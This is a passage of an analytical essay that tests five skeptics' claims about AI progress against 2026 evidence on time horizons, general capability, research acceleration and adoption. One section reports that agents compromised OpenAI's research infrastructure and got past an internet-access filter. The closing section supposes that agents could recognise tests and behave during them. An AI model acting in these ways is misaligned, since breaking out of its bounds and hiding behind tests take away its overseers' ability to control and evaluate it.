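Jobs have worried him for longer. His articles at O'Reilly Media include "Why we'll never run out of jobs" in 2016, "The End of Programming as We Know It" in February 2025 and "The World Needs More Software Engineers" in April 2026. Despite the 2025 title, he expected programmers' work to change rather than programmers to disappear. Later in April 2026 he published a set of scenarios for a "jobless future". In the opening, quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *The present is pregnant with the future*, he says that economists who once dismissed the threat to jobs now take it seriously, and mentions that the payments company Block had cut 40 per cent of its staff. He sounds less sure than he did in 2016 that there will always be jobs, but the scenarios are for planning and don't predict a jobless future.

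O'Reilly has said almost nothing about extinction. He opened the June 2023 essay with the experts' warning and closed it with the thought that designing "an AI that will not destroy us" might be what saves us, but the rest discussed corporate governance and gave no estimate of the risk. In 2017 and again in October 2025, he said that the behaviour of markets and companies deserves attention before a runaway superintelligence does. That claim is *held*, but it is about priorities and doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is.

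## Which of their claims can be tested, and how do they fare?

O'Reilly's view that companies deserve attention before superintelligence does is a judgement about priorities, so no measurement could refute it. Five other claims run more of a risk:

1. Nobody has evidence that machine intelligence grows exponentially (Kelly).
2. No mind is general-purpose (Kelly).
3. AI is a tool, not a creature (Lanier).
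4. Troublesome machines will come before truly dangerous ones, and people will correct course (Brooks and Brand).
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress, and new technology spreads slowly (Kelly, Brooks and O'Reilly).

There is now evidence for or against each claim, much of it from autumn 2026. A good deal of it comes from the companies that sell AI, because hardly anyone else has access to their laboratories.

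### Exponential on which scale?

When Kelly asked experts for evidence of exponential growth in 2017, none of them had a measure of intelligence to plot. The closest measure today is the *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

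By the account in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff hire specialists in programming, machine learning and computer security to do most of the tasks, and average the times of those who succeed. They run an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, then fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the length of the task. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. (It is a measure of difficulty. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do.)

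From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR found that an exponential fitted that data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which goes vertical at a fixed date and is the explosive version of Bostrom's formula. So the early data went against Kelly without favouring an intelligence explosion.

Later data are harder to interpret because the best models began to reach the limits of METR's tests. METR warned that its suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In February 2026 it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).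 *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on The Information, reports that the update found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests into a single number, its Capabilities Index, and reports something that sounds quite different. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year. Here are four models on both scales:

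| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon, from Lee | Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155 |

The horizon grew 180-fold while the index rose by 29 points. The two don't conflict. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index go with one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. On that rule, 14 points a year makes

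14 / 5 = 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months

which is close to what METR finds. A straight line on one scale is an exponential on the other, and nothing in nature says which scale is the right one for intelligence.

There is a simple reason why long tasks might exaggerate the change. Suppose that a task takes *n* steps, that the agent gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and that one mistake ruins everything. The agent succeeds half the time when

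(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.5, so *n* ≈ 0.69 / *e*

An agent with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. With half a per cent, this horizon is about 138 steps. Every halving of the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially, though "half as many mistakes" sounds less dramatic than "twice the horizon". This model is simplified, since real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would need more than a model of this kind to support it.

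Kelly could reply, with some support, that METR measures reliability at self-contained software jobs, which is one dimension among many. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived, that few of them punish mistakes, and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. METR's follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but very different task lengths, though the data were often less robust.

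The better objection is based on real work. Naam calculates that at 80 per cent success the horizon for research tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates built on METR's chart are 33 to 41 times longer. Some of the gap is a matter of definition, since METR's times are for a new hire who doesn't know the project, and an experienced person would be faster. But the gap is wide enough that people should be careful about concluding from a one-week horizon on the chart that an AI can do somebody's job for a week.

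Even so, "no evidence" was a fair description in 2017 but is now out of date, since there is good evidence of exponential growth for well-specified tasks. Nobody has evidence that *intelligence* grows exponentially, and Kelly would say that nobody could, because he doubts that the word refers to a single thing.

### One model, many jobs

Kelly's claim about general-purpose minds is easier to test, at least for machines. He predicted that a general-purpose mind would be worse than a specialist at each task because of trade-offs.

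GPT-6 Astra is a fair subject for the test because people have tried it on many different tasks. OpenAI reported on its launch page that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems that goes up to research mathematics. The ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a player into unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The foundation gave it two scores on the same day, which differed by harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its moves. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used features designed by OpenAI. The lower score is the one to compare with other models' scores.

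Its successor appeared in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra beats the old one on multistep professional work and on scientific work at a computer terminal, each at a third of the cost or less, and more than doubles a leading rival's pass rate on legal assignments. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that Astra simulated a car's suspension on a mountain road and produced the drawings and parts list for a radio-controlled car. OpenAI chose which results to publish, so they are advertising as well as evidence, but they still describe a single program doing the work of a lawyer, an analyst and an engineer.

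The failures are just as varied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update on how its researchers use agents, reports that agents working without human help succeed 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to customers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. It adds that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

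The evidence is most one-sided in mathematics. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a mathematician at Anthropic produced with Claude now exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that the company has cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People still have to check that the statement proved in Lean is the actual Riemann hypothesis. The same post describes AI writing as "remarkably bad".

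People who study these systems call this *jagged intelligence*. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* says it confuses people because human skill at one thing usually predicts skill at similar things, while in AI it often doesn't. In 2025 researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. Those models are long out of date, so their results don't show how Astra would do, but the same pattern appears in OpenAI's figures of 79 and 25 per cent.

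Kelly could fairly say that all this fits his view that intelligence has many dimensions. He could also cite OpenAI's launch page, where a version of the new Astra that the company sells set up for lawyers scores higher on the legal assignments than the ordinary one. This is a small example of the trade-off he predicted, and the jump from 62.7 to 99.9 when the harness suits the model may be another.

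But these specialists are the same general model with different equipment, which isn't what he meant when he compared a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife. The Capabilities Index also counts against his claim. If abilities were independent, a single number wouldn't predict much, but the index predicts the time horizon fairly well among the models METR has tested. As a forecast about machines, the claim has fared badly, except that general systems do have strange gaps in their abilities.

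### Agents that went where nobody sent them

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 bears on two claims. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It later restarted some of the work under tighter security. For two weeks it paused *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, on the latest models it meant to release. It added restrictions in August after tests of Astra. In September an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access, and OpenAI said it would stop all other training that involved tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported.

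Much here supports Lanier's claim that AI is a tool. People built the agents, set them a test, connected them badly and switched them off, and no agent had a grievance. If the public blames a rogue intelligence, the company that failed to secure the system escapes much of the blame, a problem Lanier has warned about for years.

The name also matters in court. The Yale Review quotes Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, where Lanier works, asking whether it would be fair use if he read a set of textbooks and created new knowledge. The argument works only if a model resembles a reader rather than a library. According to the same essay, two founders of AI, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, wanted to call the field "complex information processing", which would have avoided the name Lanier objects to.

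Still, the incident weakens the predictive part of his argument. If a model is a mash-up of what people have made, an engineer should be able to explain an odd output by identifying the people whose work it came from. The model's training data did include human writing about hacking. But reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever worked in the model's own attempts, and those attempts have no human author to credit or pay. Nobody at OpenAI asked for the break-in. Whatever people call such a system, it needs precautions that a hammer doesn't, because it can do elaborate things nobody asked for.

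Lanier could answer that he rejected only the mythology around AI, never the need for precautions. That is true, but it also shows how little is ruled out by his claim that AI is a tool. The claim fits an agent that obeys perfectly as well as one that runs amok, since the second would count as a badly made tool. It may be an excellent rule for assigning responsibility, but engineers can't use it to predict which agents will stay within their limits.

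At first sight, Brooks and Brand fare rather better on the same events. Troublesome machines arrived before any superintelligence, and people corrected course. OpenAI counts the weeks its researchers spend on safety and alignment, and by September the figure was 77 per cent higher than in January. OpenAI says the growth sped up after the July incident. This is much what Brand told his interviewers to expect.

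The trouble is the size of the correction. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, then a fortnight's growth multiplies it by

2^(14/110) ≈ 1.09

so a two-week pause gives up about 9 per cent, and this one covered only part of the training. The September incident followed anyway. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which InfoCity describes as "critical" for risk in computer security and the company's first public model to rate "high" for its ability to speed up the development of AI. OpenAI responded to the ratings with wider monitoring and stricter filters.

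Brooks's argument depends on each generation of machines staying around long enough for people to get used to it, and four months isn't long. It also depends on the faults being visible. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had made it public, which is quick for an investigation, but it means that Hugging Face noticed the problem before OpenAI did. Brooks might reply, perhaps rightly, that nobody was killed, that the companies are learning, and that critics always want them to learn faster.

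I would be wrong, though, to score this as a refutation of anybody. 

So far the failures have been of the kind that people survive, and with those Brand's method has worked, if slowly.

### Does more intelligence make research faster?

Kelly's attack on "thinkism" has a counterpart in computer engineering called Amdahl's law. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of some work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

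1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

The claim that intelligence is only one factor can be stated precisely. If AI did half the work instantly, the job would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do nine-tenths of the work instantly.

This can be tested on AI research itself. In Anthropic's automation index, which relies on ratings by its own models, Claude "led" under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. If we take the 26 per cent at face value and assume that work took no time at all, the formula gives a speedup of 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, which is useful but far from an explosion.

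Anthropic has also set a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion.) Anthropic then let METR spend 11 weeks checking this claim.

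The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), surprised many people. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the present speed-up to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up.

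METR's estimate seems to contradict Anthropic's August statement, and Ajeya Cotra of METR takes it to mean that the company has probably crossed its threshold. The two can just about be reconciled, because the estimate describes October, covers only tasks that are easy to score, and has an uncertainty range that extends well below two.

The acceleration is hard to verify because Anthropic had the right to redact anything and blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some of the remaining evidence comes from interviews and staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a survey with a small sample, and it admits that the new surveys are hard to interpret too. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growing spending and other inputs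 appear to explain much of the acceleration. Epoch AI's trend line for the best public models has been straight for two years, and the acceleration appears when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

Kelly has a decent reply even if METR is right. If AI can speed up only half of the work, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a factor of two, however powerful the AI is, so a twofold speedup could mean that AI has already reached that limit. An explosion would also need the slope to keep rising, as each better model speeds up work on the next, and one bend in a year of data can't show that.

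The study goes against him on bottlenecks. METR looked for signs that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months and found no significant ones. It isn't confident in that finding, though, and changed its mind several times as more information came in.

A smaller experiment favours Kelly. METR measured the cost of further gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain, and that they spend most of that time on ideas that fail. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. Models were better value than people only on small budgets, and none was beyond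 $3,300. The six didn't include the newest models, so the $3,300 threshold has probably risen since.

OpenAI's figures are mixed evidence. Between March and October, the success rate of its agents working alone rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take four to eight. Its researchers said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* noted that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. After OpenAI's September report, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objected that 3.1 times as much agent labour needn't produce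 3.1 times as much science, especially when the researchers had also received a lot more computing power.

### How fast is everybody else?

Adoption is not slow inside OpenAI. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September, and the heaviest-using tenth of researchers each used at least $23,000 worth a day.

AI use among American firms is growing at something closer to the pace Brooks describes. The share that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. New technologies rarely spread in a straight line, but if this one continued at the same rate of six points a year, the share would reach 80 per cent around 2036, less than 14 years after ChatGPT. That would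 be earlier than Brooks expects, since he allows twenty years or more for deployment at scale. But a firm can truthfully report using AI if one employee asks a chatbot to tidy up letters, while Brooks means deployment that changes how the business runs.

The claim about slow deployment is holding up well for the economy as a whole. But adoption has been fastest in the laboratories, which matter most to Bostrom's argument.

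### What nobody can decide yet

No result so far tests some of what the five believe. For example, Kelly thinks intelligence has limits, but every score to date is compatible with a limit just above the best human and with one a million times higher. Lanier himself says that no experiment will show whether a machine has an inner life.

The claim that people will correct course is even harder to settle, because the failure that would refute it might leave nobody to record it. A year without incidents would also be weak evidence. If agents stopped breaking out of their tests in 2027, the companies might have fixed them, or the agents might have become good enough at recognising a test to behave during it. Bostrom's fifth step predicts the second, and outside observers couldn't tell the two apart for a while.

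The extinction question inherits all of this, and none of the measurements above comes in units of risk.

Time, by contrast, should settle whether AI research speeds itself up. METR's view about bottlenecks covers the 12 months to roughly the autumn of 2027. If the slope is still about twice the old one by then, Kelly's picture of slow, expensive experiments will look better than it does now. If the slope has doubled again, his view will be hard to defend. The pages of METR's report that Anthropic blacked out may already contain part of the answer.
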